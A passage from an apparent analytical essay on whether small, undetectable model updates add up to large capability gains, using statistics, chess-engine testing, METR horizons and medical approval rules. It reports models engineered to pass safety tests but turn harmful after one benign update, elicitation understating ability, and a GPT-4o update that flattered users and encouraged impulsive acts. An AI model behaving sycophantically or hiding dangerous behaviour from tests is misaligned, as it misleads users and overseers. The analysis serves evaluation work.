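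The calculation also assumes that one mistake ends the attempt, but capable agents often notice their mistakes and try again. If the model always notices a failure and gets one independent second try at each step, a 95% success rate per step becomes 99.75%. It would then finish all 32 steps 92% of the time at the start and 99.7% of the time at the end. The steep rise would have come earlier, at lower values of q. The curve still has a steep part, but a developer who knows only the single-step score cannot tell where it is.

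The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has a simulated cyberattack with 32 steps. In its tests, 3 of 10 attempts completed the attack, and later 6 of 10 did. Chance could easily explain this apparent doubling of ability, because Fisher's exact test, a standard method for comparing small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.37. After a first result of 3 of 10, the later result would have needed to be at least 9 of 10 for the p-value to fall below 0.05.

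Counting the average number of steps completed uses information from failed attempts as well, since an attempt that fails at step 30 then counts for more than one that fails at step 2. How much this helps depends on where the model stands. The next table assumes that all steps are equally hard and that an attempt ends at the first failure. It gives the number of attempts each version needs for an 80% chance of detecting the difference:

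| Change in completion rate | Change in average steps | Attempts needed, scored by completions | Attempts needed, scored by steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08% to 3.4% | 4.0 to 8.7 | about 240 | about 32 |
| 30% to 60% | 18.3 to 24.9 | about 39 | about 44 |

In the first row, the reliability of each step rises from 80% to 90%. The step count doubles, but completions are so rare that the tester would probably record 0 of 10 for both versions. In the second row, which matches the Institute's two results, counting steps has no advantage over counting completions. Some attempts now reach the end while others fail early, so the step counts vary widely. Ten attempts are too few for either method. Step counts are most useful before the first complete success, when a developer most needs a warning.

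### The debate on sudden abilities

An earlier debate centered on the same arithmetic. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei and colleagues collected tasks on which smaller models performed at about chance and larger ones suddenly did well. They called these abilities emergent, and the apparent jumps suggested that nobody could predict what the next larger model would do.

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued that many apparent jumps in ability came from how researchers scored the answers. If a model must produce a multi-digit number and gets credit only when every digit is right, its chance of success is roughly its chance of getting one digit right, raised to the power of the number of digits. A smooth improvement per digit therefore produces a score that stays flat and then rises steeply.

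"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" reports three tests of whether sudden jumps in capability come from the choice of metric. First, when the GPT-3 family's arithmetic answers were scored by the number of wrong symbols instead of by exact match, the sudden rise became gradual. With exact matching but more test questions, even the smaller models scored above chance. Second, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, appeared under just two metrics, one that required an exact match and one that gave all-or-nothing credit for a multiple-choice answer. Third, a suitably harsh metric produced apparent jumps in image models.

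The first experiment is the most relevant to accumulation because it tested two remedies separately. A finer metric and a larger test each revealed progress that the original evaluation had scored as zero. A developer relying on the original evaluation would have seen no change over several improvements, then a large jump, and might have credited the whole gain to the last improvement.

Jason Wei, who led the 2022 paper, replied in *Common Arguments Regarding Emergent Abilities* (2023) that people often care about getting the exact answer. An almost correct sum is still wrong, and a cyberattack that stops at step 31 may do little damage. This objection is about what matters in use, so partial credit can still serve as an early warning.

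*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compared models' task performance with their loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. On some tasks, models stayed at chance until their loss fell below a certain value, and on some of these tasks the pattern remained under continuous metrics. Finer scoring therefore reveals hidden progress in many cases but not all. For some abilities, there may be no partial success to measure until shortly before the model can do the task.

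### Partial credit and very low success rates

A model that fails all ten attempts at a task could still have a true success rate as high as 26%, at the 95% confidence level. Even after 200 straight failures, the rate could be as high as 1.5%, which could matter a great deal if an attacker can try thousands of times. Researchers have looked for ways to measure such rates without running thousands of complete attempts.

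One way to detect small gains is to keep sampling answers until the model succeeds. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) used this approach on small models in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* and found steady improvement that ordinary scoring had missed. It works best when a program can easily check the answers, as with computer code.

If the first success comes on attempt K, the obvious estimate of the success rate is 1/K. Lucky early successes make this estimate too high on average. If the true rate is 1%, for example, the estimate averages about 4.7%. The tester can remove this bias by continuing until the second success and dividing 1 by the number of attempts before it. A developer who stops at the first success would overstate the danger on average, which is safer than understating it.

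Researchers at Google DeepMind developed a milestone method for long tasks. The tester divides a task into stages and measures the model's chance of passing each one. When the model fails a stage, a person supplies the solution so that the model can attempt the next. Multiplying the pass rates gives an estimate of the model's chance of completing the whole task. With four stages at 30% each, that estimate is 0.8%. Testing the whole task directly would produce about one success in 120 attempts, while a few dozen attempts are enough for a rough estimate of every stage.

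Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, compared this method with direct measurement. The method reduced the noise but underestimated the true success rate on many realistic tasks, and they attributed the underestimates to its restrictive assumptions. They also examined a second method, from Google DeepMind, in which an expert chooses the best of several possible actions at each step and the tester then adjusts the result for the help given. That method underestimated the success rate even more, on every task they tried.

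Multiplying the pass rates of a task's stages can underestimate how often a model completes the whole task. Suppose a task has two stages. In half of its attempts the model starts with a good plan and passes each stage 90% of the time, and in the other half it starts with a bad plan and passes each stage 10% of the time. It completes the task in 41% of attempts. But if a person corrects every failure at the first stage and the tester pools all attempts at the second, each stage has a pass rate of 50%, and the product is only 25%. The product is too low because it ignores that an attempt that passes the first stage is more likely to pass the second. The method can also miss a model that reaches the goal without passing the expected milestones.

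A constant bias would do little harm when a developer compares two versions, but an update can change the bias. If a newer version learns a shortcut around the milestones, its chance of finishing the task rises while its milestone score may stay flat or fall. Milestones are therefore useful alongside complete attempts but do not replace them well.

### Gains that the test setup does not bring out

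All of this takes the model's performance in the test as given. But a test measures the model together with its prompts, its tools and the software that connects them (its scaffold), and poor elicitation can hide ability that better-matched tasks would not reveal either. Let c be the success rate with the best elicitation available to a real user, and g the amount by which the test falls short of it. The score is then c − g, plus noise, and

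change in score = change in c − change in g.

An update can raise c without changing the score if g rises by the same amount. Suppose the running example's gain of 2 points per update appears only under the best elicitation, and the developer's old prompts bring out half of it. The score then rises by 1 point per update and by 12 over the series, although the true gain is 24. When somebody writes a better scaffold, the missing 12 points appear at once, with no change to the model's weights. A developer who attributes every change in score to the latest update will therefore misattribute this jump.

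Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* gives several reasons why a test may understate a model's abilities even when the model does not deliberately hold back. Fine-tuning on human demonstrations can teach a model to imitate people when it would do better with its own strategies. On RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, AI agents called the scoring function about eight times as often as the human participants did. There may also be too few training examples to bring out the skill. Redwood Research considers how well elicitation works to be a messy empirical question.

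Before the main test, METR tries the model on a small separate set of tasks, chooses a suitable scaffold and fixes failures that do not reflect the model's ability. The whole evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks. A developer who ships frequent updates will be tempted to skip this preparation for minor ones and reuse the previous setup, in which case g can grow.

Reusing the setup keeps changes in prompts and tools from blurring the comparison, but it also prevents the developer from improving elicitation. The developer can improve elicitation and still compare the versions fairly by rerunning the older one with the new scaffold. If the older version also gains 12 points, the scaffold explains the rise. If it gains nothing, the later updates must have added an ability that only the new scaffold brings out.

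Outsiders also improve their methods, and Redwood Research points out that while a developer can reasonably hire a team more skilled than the likely attackers, it can't replicate the entire machine-learning research community. It therefore recommends repeating the evaluations as scaffolds and training methods advance, even if the model stays the same. This lets a developer respond to worse results if the model runs on its own servers. Once the developer has published the weights, it can still discover the gain but can't withdraw the model.

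Even perfect elicitation would measure only the current version of a model. In *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues prove that two networks can give identical outputs for every input but behave differently after the same update. They rewrite two adjacent layers of a network so that the changes cancel out in its outputs but not in how training adjusts its weights. They also trained language models that passed standard tests of safety, privacy and honesty, but answered harmful requests after a single training step on harmless data. These models were built to fail in this way, and the tests concerned behaviour rather than capability, so the result does not show that ordinary updates have such effects. It does show that a developer can't use a model's test results alone to guarantee that the next update will have only a small effect.

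## Whether small gains really add up

Premise 3 is that the effects of many small updates add up in one direction. In the running example, this is true by assumption, because every update adds 2 points. Real updates vary and some reduce capability, so the total depends on whether anything pushes them in the same direction.

### Random steps and steps with a direction

Suppose that each update changes the true success rate by a random amount with mean m and standard deviation s, independently of the others. After n updates, the total change has

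mean = n × m, and standard deviation = s × √n.

If m is zero, only the second part remains. Twelve updates that each add or remove 2 points with equal probability typically move a model by about 6.9 points (2 × √12), up or down. Twelve updates that all add 2 points move it by 24. Four times as many updates would typically double the first total and quadruple the second.

Random changes can still produce a sizeable gain. If 100 updates each change the score by a random amount with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 point, the model has about a one in six chance of gaining more than 10 points, and the same chance of losing more than 10. But a small average gain eventually outweighs the randomness. If each update adds m points on average, with a standard deviation of s, the expected total gain after n updates (n × m) exceeds the standard deviation of the total (s × √n) once n exceeds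 (s/m)². If s is 1 point and m is 0.16, that happens after about 40 updates.

### How selection supplies a direction

Developers usually try more changes than they keep, and they keep the ones that score well. The kept changes therefore have a positive average effect even when the proposed changes average zero, and even if the test is too noisy to judge any single update.

Suppose a developer tests each of 100 proposed updates, whose true effects are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 1 point. The test noise is also normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 5 points, which is the standard error of a difference between two versions on the running example's 200 questions. The developer adds every update whose measured effect is above zero to the model.

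1. The observed changes have a standard deviation of √(1² + 5²) = 5.1 points. They centre on zero, so about 50 of the 100 proposals pass.
2. The positive half of a normal distribution has an average of 0.80 standard deviations. An accepted update therefore appears to gain 0.80 × 5.1 = 4.1 points on average.
3. Only 1² / (1² + 5²), or 1/26, of the variance in the observed changes comes from true effects. The expected true gain is the same share of the apparent one: 4.1/26 = 0.16 points.
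4. The accepted updates together add about 50 × 0.16 = 8 points.

The apparent gains add up to about 203 points on a 100-point scale. The real total is much smaller, and it is positive on average only because about 56% of the accepted updates are true improvements and 44% do harm. The total has a standard deviation of 7 points, so about one such series in eight ends with a loss. With 400 proposals, the expected gain is 31 points and the standard deviation is 14, so the chance of a loss is about one in 80.

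An 8-point gain is still below the 14-point minimum detectable effect of the 200-question test. If the developer compared the last version with the first, the test would show a significant difference only about one time in three. The expected gain reaches 14 points after about 180 proposals.

Stricter testing does not always make a model improve faster. The next table gives the expected result of 100 proposals under different rules:

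| Rule | Updates accepted | True gain per accepted update | True total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Accept any score above zero, noise of 5 points | 50 | 0.16 | 7.8 |
| Accept only scores above 9.8, noise of 5 points | 2.7 | 0.45 | 1.2 |
| Accept any score above zero, noise of 1 point | 50 | 0.56 | 28 |
| Accept every true improvement, no noise | 50 | 0.80 | 40 |

A developer who accepts only changes that show a statistically significant gain on the noisy test rejects nearly all of the real improvements along with the harmful changes. Accepting every change with a measured gain above zero produces six times as much improvement, although the developer then has good evidence for almost none of the individual changes.

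This all depends on the average proposal being roughly harmless. If the proposals lower the success rate by 0.16 points on average, selection with 5 points of noise produces no net gain. If they lower it by half a point, the same rule leaves the model about 15 points worse after 100 proposals. Selection also fails if the test is no better than chance, as in the experiment by Zeng and colleagues.

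The gain can carry over to a skill that nobody tests. Suppose an update's effects on a dangerous skill vary as much as its effects on the tested skill, and the two have a correlation of 0.5. Each accepted update then raises the dangerous skill, on average, by half as much as the tested skill, for a total of about 4 points per 100 proposals. If the correlation is negative, the dangerous skill declines.

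### Stockfish

The best-documented case of accumulation is Stockfish, a chess program that volunteers have improved for many years through small code changes (patches). Its developers measure strength in Elo, a rating scale for players. When opponents are evenly matched, gaining 1 Elo point raises a player's expected score by about 0.14 percentage points, counting a draw as half a win.

A new patch plays against the current version on Fishtest, a network of computers lent by volunteers. Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics* explains that the system analyses the games in pairs and uses a sequential test, which stops once the evidence is strong enough either way. A patch meant to make the program stronger has to pass first in short games and then in long ones.

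A commit log in the forum thread *Stockfish* shows how much testing it can take to detect a small gain. A patch from May 2025 made one penalty in the program's search depend on depth. It passed after 31,648 short games, with an estimated gain of 3.38 Elo, and 177,720 long games, with an estimated gain of 1.18 Elo. It won only 604 more of the long games than it lost. According to Stockfish's *Fishtest faq*, four long games take about 12 minutes on a single processor core, so the long test alone would have kept one core busy for about a year.

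The published results also show how the number of games depends on the size of the gain. With the same variation between pairs of games, detecting a 1-Elo gain with 80% probability takes about 210,000 games in a test of fixed length. Detecting a gain of 46 Elo takes about 100. These are the gains that the project has announced for its recent releases:

| Release | Compared with | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|
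| Stockfish 17 | Stockfish 16 | up to 46 Elo |
| Stockfish 17.1 | Stockfish 17 | up to 20 Elo |
| Stockfish 18 | Stockfish 17 | up to 46 Elo |
| Stockfish 19 | Stockfish 18 | up to 44 Elo |

NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20260905-0802* (2026) records the release of version 19 on 5 September 2026. Matching its gain over version 18 would take about 37 patches like the one from May 2025. The three upgrades from version 16 to version 19 add up to 136 Elo, which gives version 19 an expected score of about 69% against version 16. This is probably a little too high because each announcement gives a maximum gain, but the individual releases clearly show that the small gains accumulate.

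These totals come from matches between whole versions, so they already account for any overlap between patches. Adding up the estimates for individual patches would be less reliable because patches pass partly by luck, as in the selection calculation, so their estimated gains are too high on average.

A test far too small to detect the individual gains can still detect their total. In a forum thread from December 2025, one user reported that a development version led Stockfish 17 by 42.2 Elo after 4,902 games, with a margin of error of 4.0. A test of that size could not have detected a gain of 1 Elo. Guier (2025), in *Stockfish 20251130 rocks!*, quoted larger tests that gave 44.8 and 40.5 Elo, each with a margin of error of 1.3, up from 32 and 29 in the previous round.

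Small losses can accumulate in the same way. Stockfish's developers also accept patches that simplify the code if testing does not indicate a meaningful loss of strength. NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20251101-1029* (2025) records one that passed after 256,440 long games with 65,854 wins and 65,873 losses. Those results are compatible with anything from a loss of about 0.7 Elo to a gain of 0.6. If 50 simplifications each weakened the program by half a point, it would lose 25 Elo, more than half of a typical release's gain, and the individual tests could easily miss every one of those losses.

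Stockfish supports premise 3 but not the whole argument about unnoticed gains. The project can run tests on tens of thousands of processor cores, so it can detect most of its individual improvements. It also selects for exactly the ability it measures, winning chess games. A language model has many abilities, and an update that improves one may do nothing for another.

Chess programmers disagree about how much testing is needed for small gains to add up. In *Multiple change testing*, Muller imagines a pool of patches in which 75% add 1 Elo and 25% lose 1 Elo. Accepting 100 of them without testing would yield 50 Elo in less time than a careful tester would need to confirm one. The arithmetic is right, but the gain depends on most of the patches being good.

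### Overlap and saturation in the NanoGPT speed run

A public contest in training small language models has a similar history. Contestants try to train a model with 124 million parameters to a fixed level of prediction error as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. Each new record builds on the code of the previous one. The contest measures training speed rather than capability, but it shows whether many separate improvements to a training method still work when combined.

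METR (2026) classified the 77 records set between May 2024 and March 2026, which together cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43, a 31-fold speed-up. If all the records had been equally large, each would have cut the time by about 4.4%, but they varied, and one gained 30% from a newly released software library. Shallow and moderate ideas, such as tuning a setting or adapting a known technique, produced a speed-up of about 21-fold, and deeper ideas multiplied that by about 1.5. METR notes that the list contains only the ideas that worked.

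Failed changes are just as informative about whether gains add up. *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) describes a student project that tried a couple of dozen changes to the training code, most of which made it worse. Several failed because they overlapped with something already there. For example, the students let the model learn how sharply each part of its attention mechanism should focus, but nearly every setting returned to its original value within 200 training steps because the existing code already covered what the change could have contributed.

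One change did set a record, cutting the time from about 81.8 seconds to 81.2 (0.7%). It removed redundant information from the output of the attention layers, and the model learned how strongly to apply this correction in each place. djdumpling draws the general lesson that a replacement has to beat a component other people have tuned for months, while an addition only has to be better than nothing.

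A gain of 0.7% is much smaller than the average record's, but it is weak evidence that small gains have stopped for good, because the contest has plateaued before and then improved again. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the record reached 3 minutes by January 2025 and stayed near that level until July, by which time contestants had already applied a long list of optimisations. Over the next three months it fell to 2 minutes 20 seconds, and according to METR's figures it had fallen to 86 seconds by March 2026.

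Records in the contest can also come from luck. Training runs vary with their random starting point, or seed, so a contestant could try many seeds and submit the best result. Prime Intellect says a related track of the contest requires results to clear a statistical noise floor to prevent this. The students ran their record-setting version ten times, and on their own machine it saved an average of 0.55 seconds, more than seven times the standard error of the difference.

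### Changes that are good alone and bad together

Adding up the effects of separate updates also assumes that each has the same effect with or without the others. Sekercioglu (2024), in *Hybride replacemment strategy worse than always-replace*, quotes Muller's objection that two patches can each make a chess program stronger but weaken it in combination. The objection applies to any developer who tests every change against the same old version and then ships the successful ones together. It is weaker when each accepted change is built into the version that the next one is tested against, because the next test includes any interaction between them.

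Muller does not think such conflicts are typical. Replying to Kaufman in *Another testing question*, he wrote that the effects of improvements are "often highly additive". He suggested adding a second change, B, both to the original program and to a version that already had the first change, A. The tester then has four programs: the original, A, B and AB. If the changes add up, B improves the original and A by the same amount. The difference between those two improvements measures the interaction.

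With a noisy test, that interaction is harder to detect than either gain. If the tester measures each of the four programs separately with the same precision, the interaction has a standard error √2 times that of a difference between two programs. With the 200 questions in the running example, the minimum detectable interaction would be about 20 points.

OpenAI described such an interaction in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). On 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. As well as flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

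The update combined several candidate improvements, including better use of user feedback and memory, and more recent data. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have tipped the model towards sycophancy. One of them added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the influence of the main reward signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check.

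OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, and the small share of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the evaluations used to decide on deployment tracked sycophancy. The company released the update based on the positive results.

In this case, the model's behaviour changed but it gained no new capability, and users noticed the problem within days. The case still shows that testing the parts of an update separately can fail to predict their combined effect. The same could happen with capabilities. For example, two changes could cancel each other out, or they could produce a larger gain together than the sum of their separate effects.

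### Gains that are partly noise

Some reported improvements are not real. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied self-training, in which a model learns from its own answers. They wanted to know which problems a model starts or stops solving during training, and how many of those changes would appear even if the model had stayed the same.

Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, for three rounds. In each round the model attempted 256 mathematics problems, and a filter selected the solutions it would train on. One version kept solutions that agreed with the majority of the model's own answers. Another kept those that matched the known correct answer. For comparison, a third trained on correct solutions from a much larger model, a method called distillation. They also ran an untrained copy of Qwen3-8B through the same evaluations. Any gain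 or loss in this frozen copy's scores had to come from the measurement.

The frozen copy appeared to learn 6 of 200 problems and forget 9 when it gave one answer per problem at the temperature setting that should remove randomness. Most of these changes came from the server processing many requests at once. When Xu and colleagues sent the requests one at a time, the share of changed results fell from 8% to 2%.

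Taking more samples did not stop a popular measure of new abilities from showing false gains. That measure counts a problem as newly within reach if the original model never solved it in 128 attempts and the trained model solves it at least once. The frozen copy falsely gained 7 of the 25 problems the original had never solved, each through a single lucky answer. Requiring two correct answers removed all seven, but the stricter rule still gave a false gain for 5.8% of the problems when Xu and colleagues compared every pair of eleven evaluations of the untrained model, in both orders. Self-training by majority vote had scored 4.8% under the same rule, so its apparent gain was no larger than the noise.

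They solved this by pooling the eleven evaluations, giving 1,408 attempts per problem, and testing statistically whether the trained model did better on each problem. This method found no false gains when they held out each evaluation of the untrained model in turn and treated it as the "after" result. The next table gives the results on 60 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. The last column covers the 22 problems that the untrained model solved at most five times in 1,408 attempts. Where there are several figures, each comes from a training run with a different seed.

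| Source of the training solutions | Change in accuracy, in points | Rarely solved problems that improved |
|---|---|---|
| Own answers, majority vote | +3.3, −1.5, +0.7 | 2, 1, 0 |
| Own answers, checked against the correct one | +1.8 | 2 |
| Larger model | +13.0, +14.7, +15.8 | 10, 11, 8 |

Distillation produced a large gain every time. Majority voting could help slightly or do harm depending on the seed, even with the same method and data, so a developer who chained many majority-voting updates could not assume that their effects would add up. On the ten problems that the untrained model had never solved, the difference between distillation and majority voting was not statistically significant, so it is unclear whether distillation adds entirely new abilities.

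A rising average can also hide losses. On a larger set of 1,163 problems near the limit of the model's ability, self-training with the correct answers raised accuracy by 5.6 points, but the model failed 106 problems it had solved before. The frozen copy typically failed about 8 it had solved before. More than half of the 106 losses were larger than any change the frozen copy showed on a single problem, so they were not just problems that had started close to the line between solved and unsolved.

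In another experiment, Xu and colleagues used the majority vote as the training reward. On AIME, the model eventually collapsed into endless repetition with all three seeds. With one seed, the vote's accuracy rose from 77.9% to 85.1% just before the collapse, so a developer watching only that figure would have concluded that the training was going well.

The study covers one model family, three rounds of training and a method that changes relatively few parameters, so it does not show that self-training never accumulates gains. Its results for distillation support premise 3. How reliably updates add up seems to depend heavily on where their training signal comes from.

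### Following capability through fine-tuning

A more direct way to test premise 3 is to save checkpoints throughout fine-tuning and measure each one. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) did this with four models of 1 to 8 billion parameters in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*. They trained each model on five datasets under four settings and tested it after each of five passes through the data. Four of the five datasets had answers that a program could check, on topics such as school mathematics and science.

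Accuracy on the trained task rose throughout training for nearly all models and tasks, and the last checkpoint was generally the best. The gains were smaller for the two largest models. On the easier tasks, accuracy was high early and had less room to rise. Within one task, then, further training mostly added to earlier gains, with some saturation.

The models' rate of harmful answers followed a different pattern, generally rising during the first two passes and falling later. After training on multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions, some models also answered unrelated questions with a single letter or word. The software that judged their safety marked many of these meaningless replies as unsafe, so a loss of ability looked like an increase in danger.

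Repeated passes through the same data differ from a series of separate updates, which may use different data and pursue different goals. Vishnubhotla and colleagues also did not set out to test whether changes too small to detect add up, and no published experiment appears to have tested this directly.

Such an experiment would need a chain of perhaps a dozen updates and two tests of the same skill. A small test would stand in for the developer's routine evaluation, and its minimum detectable effect would have to be larger than the effect of each update. A much larger test, with thousands of separate questions, would measure the true change after every update, but its results would not be used to decide which updates went into the model. Repeating the chain with several seeds would show how consistent the direction of change is. Running the same evaluations on a copy that gets no further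 training would show how much of the apparent change comes from measurement alone.

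## Comparing with the last version or with a fixed one

Premise 4 is that no comparison anyone makes spans enough updates for the gain to exceed the test's resolution. Whether it holds depends partly on which older version a developer compares against. A developer using a moving reference compares each new version with the one just before it, while a developer using a fixed reference compares each new version with the same old one. Two developers could run the same test on the same series of models and reach opposite conclusions because they subtracted different scores.

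### Small differences do not chain

A model can change substantially over several updates even if no version is detectably different from the one before it. Suppose versions A, B and C score 40%, 49% and 58% on 200 questions, where a difference must exceed 9.8 points to be significant. Neither B's gain over A nor C's gain over B is significant, but C beats A by 18 points, which is well above the threshold. If a test misses differences smaller than r, the first and last versions in a chain of n updates can differ by almost n × r without the test detecting a difference between any two consecutive versions.

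In the running example, where each of twelve updates adds 2 points, the standard error of a difference stays near 5.0 points throughout. This gives the following chances of a significant result:

| Version | True success rate | Gain since the start, in standard errors | Compared with the start | Compared with the previous version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 0.4 | 7% | 7% |
| 3 | 44% | 1.2 | 22% | 7% |
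| 5 | 48% | 2.0 | 52% | 7% |
| 7 | 52% | 2.8 | 80% | 7% |
| 9 | 56% | 3.6 | 95% | 7% |
| 12 | 62% | 4.8 | over 99% | 7% |

The gain over the starting version reaches the minimum detectable effect at the seventh update, and the developer is very unlikely to miss it by the twelfth. If the developer compares each update only with the previous version, the gain from the twelfth is as hard to detect as the gain from the first.

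A developer that compares each version with the last, testing both afresh every time, has about a 58% chance of at least one significant result in twelve comparisons. The chance would be 46% even if the model never changed, so getting a significant result is little evidence of growth.

If the developer tests each version once and keeps the scores, it can measure the total gain without further testing. The twelve observed differences add up to the last score minus the first, so the noise in the intermediate scores cancels out and the total has a standard error of 5.0 points, the same as any single difference. If the developer instead retests both versions on new questions for each comparison, the noise doesn't cancel. The sum of the twelve differences then has a standard error of 17.3 points (5.0 × √12), and a total gain of 24 points is only 1.4 standard errors.

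Question-by-question comparison is less effective with an older reference, because the answers of versions further apart differ on more questions. A model that has gained 24 points must differ from its starting version on at least 24% of the questions. If they differ on 30%, the minimum detectable effect on 200 questions is 10.8 points, compared with 6.3 for closer versions that differ on 10%. But the gain has grown much faster than the minimum detectable effect, so it is still easier to detect against the older reference.

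### Four models in nine months

Published measurements contain chains of this kind. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) lists these estimates of the 50% time horizon, the human working time of tasks that a model completes half the time:

| Model | Developer | Release | Horizon in minutes | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | February 2025 | 60 | 32 to 106 |
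| o3 | OpenAI | April 2025 | 121 | 74 to 201 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 214 | 117 to 480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | November 2025 | 320 | 170 to 729 |

Each interval overlaps the next, but the interval for Claude 3.7 Sonnet ends at 106 minutes and the one for Claude Opus 4.5 begins at 170. A reader who compared each model only with its predecessor could call every step inconclusive, even though the horizon grew more than fivefold.

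Checking for overlap is a crude test because two equally wide 95% intervals stop overlapping only when the estimates are about 2.8 standard errors of the difference apart, whereas 1.96 is enough for significance. The pattern also holds when the differences are tested directly. On a logarithmic scale, with the four estimates treated as independent, the three steps are 1.8, 1.3 and 0.8 standard errors, so none is significant, but the total change from first to last is significant at 3.5.

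But the estimates aren't independent, because all four models took the same tasks. METR's intervals include the uncertainty from the choice of tasks, and an unusually easy set would have raised all four horizons. Comparing two models task by task removes much of this shared uncertainty. METR made this kind of comparison between two pieces of agent software by running o3 with each on the same tasks. The horizons were 94 minutes (49 to 171) and 78 minutes (39 to 150). These intervals overlap almost completely, but the task-by-task comparison showed that o3 scored significantly higher with one program than with the other. The data METR already has might also be enough to distinguish neighbouring models in the chain.

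The chain also mixes models from two companies, so it does not track successive updates to one model. METR revised the values in March 2026 after finding a mistake in how it fitted its curves. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less. If Claude Opus 4.5 had lost the full 20%, the lower end of its interval would have dropped to about 136 minutes, still above 106 minutes.

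*You're gonna need a bigger boat*, a critique of METR's measurements on the forum LessWrong, complains of the same pattern over a longer period. It calls Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) obviously more capable than GPT-4 (March 2023), yet the two models' intervals overlap substantially. It accepts that the trend is visible over several years but not over shorter periods. One of the time-horizon paper's main authors had already warned, in a note from METR (2026), that many people overstate the precision of the measurements.

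### A longer chain with smaller steps

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmark results into one score per model. Its scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In a September 2026 table of its scores, twelve models held the record in turn, from o1 in December 2024 at 142.7 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 at 162.5. The eleven increases from one record to the next range from 0.3 to 3.2 points and average 1.8.

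No record holder is clearly separated from the one before, because their 90% intervals overlap. GPT-5 has no interval because it helps to define the scale, but its value of 150 lies inside the intervals of both its neighbours. The intervals of the first and last record holders are far apart, with o1's ending at 143.7 and Claude Fable 5's starting at 159.3. If GPT-5 is the fixed reference, the first record holder whose whole interval lies above it is Gemini 3 Pro, released three months later.

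Frequent releases help keep the steps small. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* counts 17 changes at the top of the index since February 2024, with a median stay of about seven weeks. At Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year, seven weeks of progress is about 1.9 points. These models also come from competing companies. A model is more likely to set a record if its measured score happens to be too high, so the individual steps are even less certain than they look.

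### Bio-creep

Medical statisticians use the term "bio-creep" for the gradual decline that can occur when each new drug is compared with the previous one instead of a fixed reference. A non-inferiority trial tests whether a new drug is at most slightly worse than an existing one, which may be acceptable if the new drug is cheaper or has fewer side effects. Suppose the margin is 5 percentage points and the existing drug helps 70% of patients. A new drug that helps 66% is within the margin. If the next trial uses that drug as the comparison, a drug that helps 62% is also within the margin. After five such trials, the current treatment helps 50%, perhaps no more than a placebo would.

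*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) examined whether the same could happen to diagnostic software that learns. Until 2019, the US Food and Drug Administration had approved only "locked" algorithms, which do not change after approval. That year it proposed letting manufacturers release updates under a procedure agreed in advance, without a new review each time, but did not specify what the procedure should be.

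Feng and colleagues simulated several candidates. They judged software by its sensitivity (the share of ill patients it identifies) and its specificity (the share of healthy people it correctly clears). An update counted as an acceptable successor if neither figure was more than 5 points worse and at least one was better. The main rules were:

- Reset, which tests each proposed model against the last approved one. This is a moving reference.
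- Baseline, which tests it against the first approved model. This is a fixed reference.
- BAC (for "bad approval count"), which tests it against every model approved so far, starting with the oldest and stopping at the first failure.
- BABR ("bad approval and benchmark ratios"), which makes the same comparisons but tolerates more bad approvals if the software is demonstrably improving.

A bad approval here means approving a model that is not an acceptable successor to every model approved before it. BAC limits the expected number of bad approvals to 0.2 within any window of 15 time steps. Each new test uses part of a budget for the risk of a wrong approval, and that part becomes available again once the test has dropped out of the window. BABR also adds to the budget when a model proves superior to the last proven improvement.

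In the first simulation, the proposals got slowly worse. Each was 2.5 points worse than the current model on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, with the two measures alternating roles. In the second, the proposals improved for fifteen steps, then alternated between declining and improving every ten steps. Each figure below is an average over 50 runs, and the number of approvals includes the first model. "Bad" is the expected number of bad approvals in the worst window.

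| Rule | Decline: approved | Decline: final sensitivity | Decline: bad | Rise and fall: approved | Rise and fall: final sensitivity | Rise and fall: bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the first model | 1.0 | 78.8% | 0 | 1.0 | 69.7% | 0 |
| Reset | 9.9 | 71.5% | 1.18 | 3.7 | 80.1% | 0.02 |
| Baseline | 2.2 | 77.9% | 0.06 | 43.4 | 74.9% | 6.30 |
| BAC | 2.0 | 77.8% | 0 | 2.9 | 79.9% | 0 |
| BABR | 1.9 | 77.7% | 0 | 2.9 | 79.9% | 0 |

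Under steady decline, Reset lost about 7 points in both sensitivity and specificity, more than the 5-point margin set for each approval. Baseline lost only about 1 point, because a model that fell too far below the original could no longer pass.

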